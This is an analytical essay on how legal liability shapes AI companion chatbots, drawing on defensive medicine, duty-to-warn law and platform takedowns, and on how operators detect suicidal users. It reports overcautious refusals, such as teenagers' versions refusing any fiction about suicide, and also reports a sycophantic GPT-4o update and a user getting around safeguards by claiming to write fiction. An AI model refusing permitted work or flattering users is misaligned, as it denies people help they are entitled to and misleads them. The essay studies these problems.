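In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him briefly detained, but a supervisor released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". The ruling extended therapists' duty of care to people who were not their patients.

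Therapists could now be held liable for warning a possible victim as well as for failing to warn one. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who warned someone and was then held liable for breaching confidentiality. Clinicians lobbied for clearer statutes, and 37 states had them by 2006. Some require a warning and others only permit one. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* adds that under these statutes a warning alone always satisfies the duty. That gives therapists something close to a safe harbour, but continuing to treat the patient might prevent more violence than warning a possible victim.

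Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested whether the duty saved lives by comparing changes in homicide rates in states that adopted duty-to-warn laws with changes in states that didn't. He concluded that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 per 100,000 people, which would mean 40 more homicides a year in a state of 10 million.

An earlier version of the study, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, covers 1981 to 2003 and explains how this could happen. Patients who know that a therapist may report them might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists might turn away patients who seem dangerous. Edwards cites one survey in which 25% of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to talk about violent or sensitive matters, and another in which 60% did. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted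 to get rid of a law that exposed them to lawsuits.

The mechanism is plausible, but the estimate seems too large. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If that figure also held in the United States, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. The group the duty could affect is somewhat larger, because it includes people who would have sought therapy under a different law, but the required increase is still huge for a duty that most therapists rarely have to act on.

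The timing of adoption also complicates Edwards's result. About half the states had adopted some form of the duty by 1986, and American crime rose through the 1980s and fell abruptly in the 1990s for reasons economists still debate. Edwards's method removes permanent differences between states and changes that affect them all equally, but it can't fully remove the effect of a crime wave that hit early adopters harder. When states adopt a law at different times, this kind of comparison can also mislead because it uses early adopters as a benchmark for later ones while the law is still changing behaviour in the early states. Courtemanche and Garuccio raise that problem about older malpractice studies, and it applies here too. Edwards reports that his result held up in alternative models and falsification tests, so it shouldn't be dismissed, but it is better evidence that a duty to warn can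 backfire than of how often it does.

For companion chatbots, the closest equivalent is an alert to parents. If a girl knows the operator will alert her father when she writes about suicide, she may stop writing about it, and the operator loses its chance to help her. California's legislators reduced this risk when they narrowed SB 1119's alerts to credible and imminent threats.

### Copyright takedown notices

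Online platforms are a closer comparison for AI companion operators than doctors and therapists, who deal with one patient at a time. Platforms deal with millions of users and usually protect themselves by deleting something.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American platform avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice and meets some other conditions. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined by hand a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender wanted to protect. Nearly 30% were questionable in some way, for example because the use might have been legal.

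Urban and her colleagues could see which requests were questionable, but not how many led to wrongful removals, because a court might have upheld many of them and Google rejects some. Automated requests to a search engine are also weak evidence of what happens at a small photography site. But in interviews for the same study, some platforms said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because keeping it could expose them to ruinous damages.

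This is a case of the collateral censorship described earlier, and it happened under a fairly clear rule with a safe harbour. Platforms keep that protection by removing material, with little check on whether the removal was right. Users can send a counter-notice to restore it, but few do. A safe harbour for companion operators could fail in the same way if it rewarded them for ending conversations that seemed risky without checking how many were safe.

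### FOSTA and the closure of personal ads

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of platforms' Section 230 immunity in sex trafficking cases and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist closed its American personals section within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill, saying it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about sex work around the same time.

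Craigslist's removal of its entire personal ads section is unusually direct evidence of over-restriction. Craigslist named FOSTA as its reason, and most people using the section were looking for legal relationships. The ads were mostly free, so Craigslist gave up little revenue by deleting them. The closure doesn't prove that FOSTA did more harm than good, since some traffickers used personal ads.

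In *Sex Trafficking* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how officials had used FOSTA. By March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision, and nobody had yet won damages under it. Prosecutors already had other laws that worked, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. They had also seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, just before FOSTA took effect. GAO found that the market had scattered after Backpage closed and that some platforms had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to get evidence.

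Even with so few prosecutions, FOSTA could alarm website owners because they faced up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. Most AI companion laws carry only financial penalties. The federal GUARD Act would be much closer to FOSTA because it includes criminal penalties.

### Small forums under the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act led operators much smaller than Craigslist to close their sites. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran the cycling forum LFGSS, announced plans to close it and about 300 other small communities on the same hosting service, citing the work of complying and the personal risk. The Hamster Forum and Urban Dead, a browser game that had run for almost 20 years, shut down in March 2025 as the Act's duties on illegal content came into force.

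None of these sites looked dangerous, and Ofcom, the regulator, asks much less of small, low-risk services than of large ones. A hamster forum was never likely to be fined anywhere near the maximum of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But a volunteer still has to read the guidance, write a risk assessment and live with some uncertainty for a site that earns nothing. A company with a legal department might have read the guidance and concluded that it was safe to stay open.

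These are individual cases, and nobody knows what share of small forums closed. Some owners may already have been tired of running a forum and close to quitting. But the cases do show that proportionate duties and a safe harbour aren't enough if finding out what the duties require takes too much time or money.

### How far the comparison holds

Four features help to explain why these fields responded differently, and companion operators differ from each field on at least one of them.

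| Field | Who bears the cost of refusal | Clarity of the standard | Insurance and professional custom | Can users go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Patients, though insurers pay for extra tests | Moderate | Strong | Often, but rarely in an emergency |
| Therapists | Patients and possibly their victims | Fairly clear where a statute defines the duty | Strong | Yes, but usually under the same state law |
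| Platforms | Users who lose posts or communities | Clear for copyright, less so under FOSTA and the Online Safety Act | Weak, especially for small sites | Often, but communities may scatter |
| Companion operators | Users | Mostly unclear | Weak so far | Yes, but usually without the relationship |

The main reason not to apply medicine's 5% figure to chatbots is that most of the medical research measures extra care, which doctors are usually paid for, whereas a chatbot that refuses to talk gives the user less. The nearest equivalent to an unnecessary scan is an unnecessary hotline message, which costs the operator almost nothing and looks good in court, so operators will probably add too many of them. The evidence that doctors leave high-risk specialties is more relevant to refusals and exclusions, but it is also more mixed.

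Patients' insurers and an operator's customers can sometimes restrain defensive behaviour. *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) found that malpractice reforms reduced defensive treatment of less severe heart disease by a smaller amount in areas where many patients had managed care, a form of insurance that controls spending, apparently because insurers had already stopped some of it. Subscribers who leave an overcautious companion app have a similar effect on its operator, but a teenager on a free account has very little influence.

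Clear legal duties can still produce bad results. Copyright law sets out fairly precisely how platforms can protect themselves, yet they remove too much. Therapists can satisfy their duty with a warning that may drive patients away. The effect on users depends more on whether the easiest way to comply also helps them. The finding that better clinical standards may improve care is encouraging for rules such as Colorado's draft, which specifies what operators should test. But those clinical standards drew on medical research and guidelines, and there is no comparable evidence yet on how a chatbot should answer a lonely 15-year-old.

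Insurance and custom probably make doctors less sensitive to changes in the law. Insurance pays most malpractice damages, although it can't prevent the stress or the harm to a doctor's reputation. Courts also judge doctors largely by what the profession accepts, so a doctor who follows common practice is reasonably safe. Custom protects other businesses less. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most of the industry didn't provide them. A companion operator therefore can't rely on doing what its rivals do, and insurers have few past cases to draw on when advising it. Operators may react more strongly than emergency doctors did in Texas, at least until they develop shared standards.

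Even with those protections, doctors have reason to be nervous. Kessler cites research in which only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that led to payment showed no evidence of negligence. Payment depended more on the severity of the injury than on the doctor's conduct. If juries treat chatbot operators similarly, a careful operator could still expect to pay after a death, and would have more reason to avoid conversations about suicide than to improve them.

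The closures after FOSTA and the Online Safety Act are most relevant to products that earn their operators little. A volunteer who offers a companion built on an open model is in much the same position as the owner of the hamster forum. OpenAI is more like Craigslist, because it could drop romantic role play and still sell a homework helper and a coding assistant. Replika's business is companionship, so it has a much stronger reason to stay and defend its choices.

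Users can usually replace a chatbot within minutes, which limits the damage when one refuses a factual question. Switching helps much less when someone loses a companion that remembers two years of conversations. Users who switch may also end up with a foreign operator that ignores the law, or run a model on their own computer with no crisis protocol. GAO's account of sex advertising moving abroad suggests this risk is real, although a 14-year-old who wants someone to talk to has less reason than a trafficker to seek out an obscure foreign service.

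## What companion operators have changed under pressure

Replika, Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta have all restricted their chatbots since 2023. Critics of vague duties of care predict over-restriction, and these changes are early evidence of it only if legal pressure caused them and they harmed users more than they protected them. Comparing the dates of the changes with those of the legal pressure helps show whether the pressure caused them.

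It is harder to say which changes went beyond what the law required. Before November 2025, hardly any American statute required companion operators to adopt safeguards, so nearly every safeguard went beyond the statutes. But negligence law, which requires reasonable care, applied throughout and may have made some of those safeguards mandatory.

| Change | What came shortly before | Likeliest cause |
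|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role play, February 2023 | Italian regulator's order | The order, though it didn't require this |
| Replika restores it for existing users, March 2023 | Subscribers' protests | Commercial |
| Meta retrains its chatbots for teenagers, August 2025 | Press report on its internal guidelines | The report and the political reaction |
| OpenAI announces parental controls and stricter rules for teenagers, September 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit | Litigation |
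| OpenAI promises looser rules for adults, October 2025 | Users' complaints | Commercial |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | More lawsuits, a new California law and a federal bill | Litigation and political pressure |
| Meta pauses AI characters for teenagers, January 2026 | An approaching trial in New Mexico | Unclear, probably litigation |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Lawsuits over the model, and falling use | Unclear |
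| OpenAI shelves erotic content, March 2026 | Concerns among staff and investors | Unclear |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Lawsuits, and SB 1119 nearing passage | Litigation and expected law |

No statute in force at the time required any of these changes. Statutes have required other changes, such as New York's notices every three hours, but few people would call such mild measures over-restriction.

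### Replika and the Italian order

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that Replika had no real age checks, gave sexual replies to minors, and posed risks to emotionally fragile people. Within days Luka stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role play with adults as well as children, both in Italy and far beyond it. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had never intended the app for that purpose, although the company had run sexually suggestive advertisements. In late March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

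The order applied to one country, and an age check would have addressed its main objection more directly, but Luka removed a feature for adults in places where the regulator had no authority. The regulator suspended the order in June 2023 on several conditions, but in 2025 it found that Luka's age checks were still inadequate and fined the company €5 million. Luka had over-restricted adults without restricting children enough, and removing the feature did little to solve its legal problem.

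The timing suggests that the order triggered the change, but Luka may already have been planning one, perhaps to make the app more respectable. The partial restoration is easier to explain, because paying customers were angry and Luka wanted to keep them. Customers who joined later had never had the feature, so Luka had less reason to give it to them.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

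After Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. The pressure grew in the autumn of 2025. Three more families sued on 15 September (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The next day, a mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her autistic son had become a target of grooming and psychological abuse on the app. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, and senators introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October.

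One day later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then it would limit their chat time, initially to two hours a day. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes the decision as a response to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.

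SB 243 wasn't yet in force, and it allowed Character.AI to keep its teenage users if the company met modest duties to them. The GUARD Act would have required a ban, but Congress had only just received the bill. The company's ban therefore looks like a clear case of an operator going further than any statute required, and litigation is the best explanation for it.

Money probably made it easier for Character.AI to exclude minors. During the company's later bankruptcy, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported roughly 21 million American accounts, of which over 2 million, or about a tenth, belonged to minors. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, so if minors chatted as much as everyone else, they cost it about $1 million a month. Its revenue has never exceeded about $5.3 million a month,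 so even if minors were as valuable to advertisers and as likely to subscribe as adults, they brought in at most about $530,000 a month. Excluding them may have saved the company money, although a smaller audience could have made it less attractive to investors.

Character.AI is a poor guide to what a profitable operator would do, because a company that loses money on each user gives up little by turning some away. Even a modest legal risk can be enough reason to do so.

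The ban was also incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that Character.AI planned a separate experience for under-18s, and that there were doubts about how the company would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued in January, alleging that the change was not a complete ban and that the age checks were weak. If the allegations are right, teenagers who had given their real age lost the most, while those who lied could keep talking to a product set up for adults.

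### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company's accounts don't give much support to critics of liability who could present the bankruptcy as the withdrawal they warned about.

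From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). It spent another $19.7 million on pay and benefits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from Adams's declaration to the court. Together these come to about $9.5 million a month. Peak revenue was $4 million a month less than that, so the company would have lost money even with no legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company says in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

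The same figures put a rough limit on legal costs. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, gives revenue of $5.3 million and an operating loss of $8–9 million for August 2026, which implies costs of around $14 million. Subtracting the monthly average for computing and pay leaves $4–5 million, which had to cover legal bills, marketing, development expenses other than staff and computing, and overheads.

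Lawsuits could still have hurt the company beyond its legal bills. A business that loses this much depends on investors, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared them away. Bot Mutiny reports that the company told the court it was short of cash partly because of high costs, possible liability in lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises the company's explanation that high development costs caused its failure. The company had already cut those costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Litigation probably hastened a failure that was likely anyway.

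The app looks set to survive. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer worth over $32 million. The News International reports that $24.7 million of this is cash and that the investment fund Octave Fund I backs the buyer. Disney bid $20 million and won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and other intellectual property. Adults would keep their characters and chat histories, while the accounts and data of under-18s would not go to the buyer. A coalition of 42 attorneys general has objected to the transfer of chat histories without firm privacy protections. The sale is not final, and the bankruptcy court will consider it on 7 and 8 December.

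Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so an injured family that wins a case might not be able to collect from the new owner. The two bids include about $45 million in cash if Disney pays entirely in cash, while Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) puts the company's liabilities at $50–100 million. One more lawsuit is therefore little threat to an operator in this position.

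### OpenAI's tightening and loosening

User complaints have led OpenAI both to curb ChatGPT's effusiveness and to restore it. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days because users found it absurdly sycophantic. No law or lawsuit prompted the withdrawal. In August it replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users when they complained.

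The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it released at the end of September. On 16 September, the day of the Senate hearing on chatbots, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would estimate users' ages and that the version for teenagers would refuse to flirt. It would also refuse to discuss suicide or self-harm, even in creative writing.

The rule on creative writing is one of the clearest candidates for over-restriction in OpenAI's record. No statute required it, and read literally, it would stop a 17-year-old from getting help with a short story about a friend's death. OpenAI could reply that the Raines allege their son got around its safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. A blanket refusal blocks that workaround, but it also denies help to every teenager who really is writing a story. OpenAI might have chosen a narrower rule, such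 as refusing details of methods while still helping with the story, if it had expected a court to count that distinction in its favor.

In October, Altman gave evidence of over-restriction when he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He promised a more human-like personality for those who wanted it, and erotic content for verified adults from December. The announcement came the day after Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter bill on chatbots for minors. OpenAI probably acted because adults wanted fewer refusals and it wanted to keep them as customers, though the veto may also have encouraged it.

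OpenAI's admission is some evidence, since the company could see how people used the product. But it was also convenient for announcing a popular change, and OpenAI published no figures on how many conversations the restrictions had spoiled or how many people they had protected.

In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction, which estimates from a user's behaviour and account details whether they are under 18. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version, and adults placed there by mistake have to prove their age. This makes looser rules for other adults easier to defend. But OpenAI postponed its planned erotic content twice, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely, amid concerns among staff and investors. Those concerns may have included legal liability, embarrassment, or a wish to spend money on more profitable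 products.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 is just as hard to interpret. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Several lawsuits blamed GPT-4o in particular, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to remove it, but companies also regularly retire old models because running them costs money.

OpenAI followed with ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, when SB 1119 was close to passing but almost a year before most of its duties would apply. OpenAI had legal reasons to launch it, but chose to give teenagers a restricted version rather than exclude them. Character.AI, which faced similar accusations, shut teenagers out of open-ended chat. Teenagers are probably worth more to OpenAI than to Character.AI, since a student who learns to rely on ChatGPT for homework may pay for it later. OpenAI can also afford the engineering and the lawsuits.

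### Meta's limits for teenagers

Meta made its first changes after Reuters published parts of an internal document on 14 August 2025 that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages. A Senate inquiry began the next day. By the end of the month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, to avoid romantic conversations with them, and to direct them to expert help instead. It also limited the AI characters that teenagers could use.

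Ending romantic conversations with children is hard to describe as over-restriction. Refusing to discuss disordered eating or self-harm with them is harder to justify, because a girl who is worried about a friend may want to know how to talk to her. Referring the girl elsewhere helps only if she is willing to follow up.

In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. Meta announced the pause days before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, so litigation is a plausible cause. But Meta had announced the parental controls three months earlier, and pausing a feature until its replacement is ready is also ordinary product management.

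### Evidence that operators restrict too little

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests of more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised, but some protections got worse after the launch. The testers also set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on them, and no parent received an alert.

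Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) adds that the product failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense treats as red lines. ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but it still invited users to continue the conversation, even in a simulated crisis. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. That could be partly right, since researchers posing as teenagers on new accounts may not produce the same signals as a child who has used the product for a year. But there seems to be no good reason why alerting a parent to an explicit statement should require a long account history.

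The rating is good evidence that legal pressure has not already made OpenAI too careful with teenagers in crisis. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because a chatbot can fail to recognise that a teenager is suicidal and also refuse to help with a short story. Only tests with harmless prompts would reveal the second problem. The results fit the incentives described earlier. OpenAI reliably blocks sexual role play, which is embarrassing and fairly easy to recognise, but does worse at responding to distress, which is more difficult.

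Common Sense's recommendation also shows how pressure to exclude teenagers can build. The group called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. OpenAI had kept teenagers on a restricted version, which may have brought it worse publicity than turning them away would have. Other operators may conclude that excluding teenagers is better for their reputation.

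McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR in September that technology companies were also trying to write state safety rules so that they exempt some of the companies' key products. This suggests they want to keep offering those products without the restrictions. But a company that feared the rules would cripple a useful product would lobby for the same exemption, so the lobbying alone can't show whether the restrictions would be excessive. The wording of an exemption is better evidence. A company worried about homework help could ask for an exemption that covers only that, whereas an exemption for any general assistant would also cover one that a teenager confides in every night.

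Legal pressure has evidently not stopped companies from selling companionship. PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. Some groups could still have lost access, since adults' spending can raise the total even while operators shut out teenagers, who spend little.

Teenagers who lose one app can also try another. Many smaller companion apps ask only for a date of birth. *'Lobotomized'*, a report by 404 Media, describes Character.AI users who were already furious about the app's changes. There is little direct evidence of where the teenagers went. A Pew Research Center survey found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI in the weeks before it announced the ban, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. Repeating the survey could show whether they switched to other chatbots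 or stopped using them.

The closest measured comparison is a study of pornography searches by Lang and colleagues (2025). In American states that began requiring age checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Most of those people were probably adults avoiding an identity check, so the numbers don't apply directly to teenagers using companions. But the study does show that a restriction on careful operators can send a large share of users to careless ones. If that happens with companions, teenagers lose the better-guarded product and gain little protection, which would make Character.AI's ban look worse. Regulators would also need to pursue the smaller apps, because stricter duties on the large ones could make the problem worse.

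### Data that would separate the causes

State laws that begin on different dates offer the best opportunity to measure how such laws change what companions refuse. New York's list of banned features takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers could send the same harmless prompts from teenage accounts in New York and in a state without such a law, once in December and again in February. In a hypothetical result, refusals rise from 4% to 9% in New York and from 4% to 5% in the other state. The one-point rise in both states would probably come from a general update to the model, and the other four points in New York would be the likely effect of its law. The prompts should include some that the law plainly allows, since refusing those would be the over-restriction that critics predict.

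This comparison fails when an operator changes its product everywhere at once, as Luka did after an order from one country. The rise would then be the same in both states, so the law would appear to have no effect. Researchers could instead compare operators. If companies facing lawsuits tighten their rules at the same time as companies facing none, litigation is unlikely to be the main cause.

404 Media reports that Character.AI users complained about advertisements, usage limits and less choice of models along with "frustrating guardrails". Users may struggle to tell commercial changes from safety measures, since replies that suddenly seem dull could come from a new safety filter or a cheaper model. The motive for a time limit can be easier to detect. If subscribers can pay to remove it, the operator probably didn't introduce it to protect them. A limit that applies to every minor, including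 those who pay, is more likely to be a response to legal or safety concerns.

The companies hold the most direct evidence. Before OpenAI decided that ChatGPT wouldn't discuss suicide in teenagers' fiction, somebody there presumably considered alternatives and recorded why the company rejected them. Lawyers for the Raines and other families can demand these records, but they have little reason to look for proof that OpenAI restricted too much. A regulator could require operators to report what each new restriction was for, how many conversations it blocked and how many of those turned out to be safe.

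## Whether chatbots can tell dangerous conversations from ordinary ones

An operator can count the safe conversations it blocked only if it can recognise them. With perfect detection, it would never have to cut off a widow talking about her husband in order to protect a suicidal teenager. The worse its detection, the more it must choose between restricting people who are in no danger and overlooking people who are.

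### How detection works

The fastest method is a classifier, a small AI model that scores text for how likely it is to express something, such as suicidal thoughts. The operator chooses the score that triggers an intervention, which can happen before the user sees a reply. A classifier takes little enough computing power to run on every message, but one that scores messages separately may give "I can't do this any more" the same score whether the user is talking about staying alive or finishing a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. When it flags a conversation, a banner with helpline details appears.

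The model that writes the reply can also use the earlier conversation to detect signs of danger. Its training affects whether it then asks a question, suggests a hotline or refuses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company works with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, partly so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to engage.

A separate monitor can read the whole conversation, as it happens or afterwards. It can connect a remark about sleep with one about missed classes an hour earlier, but it is slower, and the user may have left by the time it finishes. Human reviewers are slower still. They usually see only what software has flagged, so they can correct false positives but rarely find cases it missed.

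Operators can combine these methods. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the study's six authors. One model flags anything that might indicate suicide or self-harm, and a slower one checks each flag. If the second model agrees, the user sees a banner with crisis resources, and software watches the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot also judges risk separately. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the flagging system missed it, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources.

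### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Fraser and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a share of interactions, but their total of more than a million conversations a week is still correct because each of these users had at least one such conversation. OpenAI's figure for messages is 0.05%, which includes implicit signs.

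ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a detector flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 1.14 million people and misses 60,000. It also flags about 8 million of the other 798.8 million users, so only one flag in eight is right. In general, if p is the share of users who show the signs, s the share of those users whom the detector catches, and f the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, then

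share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Because dangerous conversations are so rare, the detector's false positive rate matters far more than the share of dangerous conversations it catches. Catching 100% of them instead of 95% would hardly change the share of flags that are correct, but the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14% before half the flags were correct. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a test for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

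Even a correct flag in this example means only that someone showed explicit signs, and most people who show them will not attempt suicide. The 0.15% figure is also uncertain because OpenAI estimated it using imperfect detection.

Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Ash, without seeing the software's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A monitor that analyzed whole conversations had flagged all six, plus five that were safe. It had passed over 99.2% of the safe conversations, but only just over half its flags were right. If 0.15% of conversations had been dangerous instead of 1%, the same error rates would have made about 15% of flags right. With only six cases, the monitor's true detection rate could also be much lower than 100%. Stamatis and colleagues put the lower limit at 54%.

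A second check makes the flags more accurate but misses more people. Suppose a slower model reviews the 9.1 million flags from the ChatGPT example, keeping 90% of the correct ones and discarding 95% of the false ones. About 72% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise from 60,000 to 174,000. This also assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, when both may well flag the same crime novel.

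A monitor can flag more conversations than people can review. In September 2025, Slingshot ran its monitor four times on each of 10,000 conversations and sent clinicians any that it flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. Only 45 of those 276 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the clinicians couldn't keep up with the false positives. In December the company required at least three flags out of four, and 35 of the 68 conversations that met this threshold were correctly flagged. The stricter threshold probably did little harm, because in the September conversations flagged only once or twice, every user who needed crisis resources had received them.

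### Signs scattered through a conversation

These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but it depends heavily on how people express distress. Most of the models Peart and colleagues tested responded much worse when worrying remarks were scattered through a conversation than when they appeared together. Three mental health support workers in London helped write the study's nine scenarios, which vary in seriousness.

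The last reply could ignore the distress, express sympathy, gently suggest support, firmly direct the user to it, or put the user's safety before the task. Two support workers independently chose the response they would expect, and the researchers used the milder choice when the two workers disagreed. An AI judge then graded the replies from more than 7,400 conversations.

GPT-5.5 met the standard in only 3% of the scattered conversations. It suggested at least some support in 71% of them, but the support workers usually wanted more. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57%. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting the standard in 97% of conversations when the remarks appeared together and 87% when they were scattered. The support workers, by contrast, hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were scattered.

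The researchers tested the models without the instructions, extra classifiers and memory that operators add, so the actual apps may do better. The headline score also rewards overreaction because it counts any reply at least as strong as the standard as a success. A chatbot that asked about the user's safety in every conversation would score 100%. The study is good evidence that most of these models miss gradual distress, but it doesn't show how much fixing that would disrupt other users' conversations.

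Peart and colleagues suggest that operators may have designed their safeguards around acute crises partly because responses to explicit statements are easier to write into a policy, test and defend. Their data can't confirm this, but it fits the legal incentives, since California and New York require crisis protocols for when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

### What operators and clinicians have measured

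OpenAI has reported much better results for its own models. In October 2025 it said that its updated GPT-5 followed its rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, where its safeguards had previously weakened.

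OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But the 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's own rules, and the clinicians who rated its responses agreed only 71–77% of the time. Peart and colleagues cite another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others cared more about keeping the patient talking or cultural context.

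Independent studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that chatbots handle explicit statements well but hints badly. In one that Peart and colleagues summarise, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but 52% of implicit ones. In another, GPT-5 referred to suicide risk in 42% of replies to culturally specific warning signs, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. A third found that models responded inappropriately to common mental health symptoms at least 20% of the time on average, while human therapists did so 7% of the time.

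Few of these tests would show whether a chatbot overreacts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) has a more useful design because its 90 simulated conversations include users at no, low, high and immediate risk, who differ in how openly they talk. Clinicians rate each conversation without knowing which chatbot produced it. A developer could use the same set-up to test whether a chatbot that identifies more of the guarded high-risk users also starts sending hotline numbers to people who are only tired.

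### How researchers measure over-refusal

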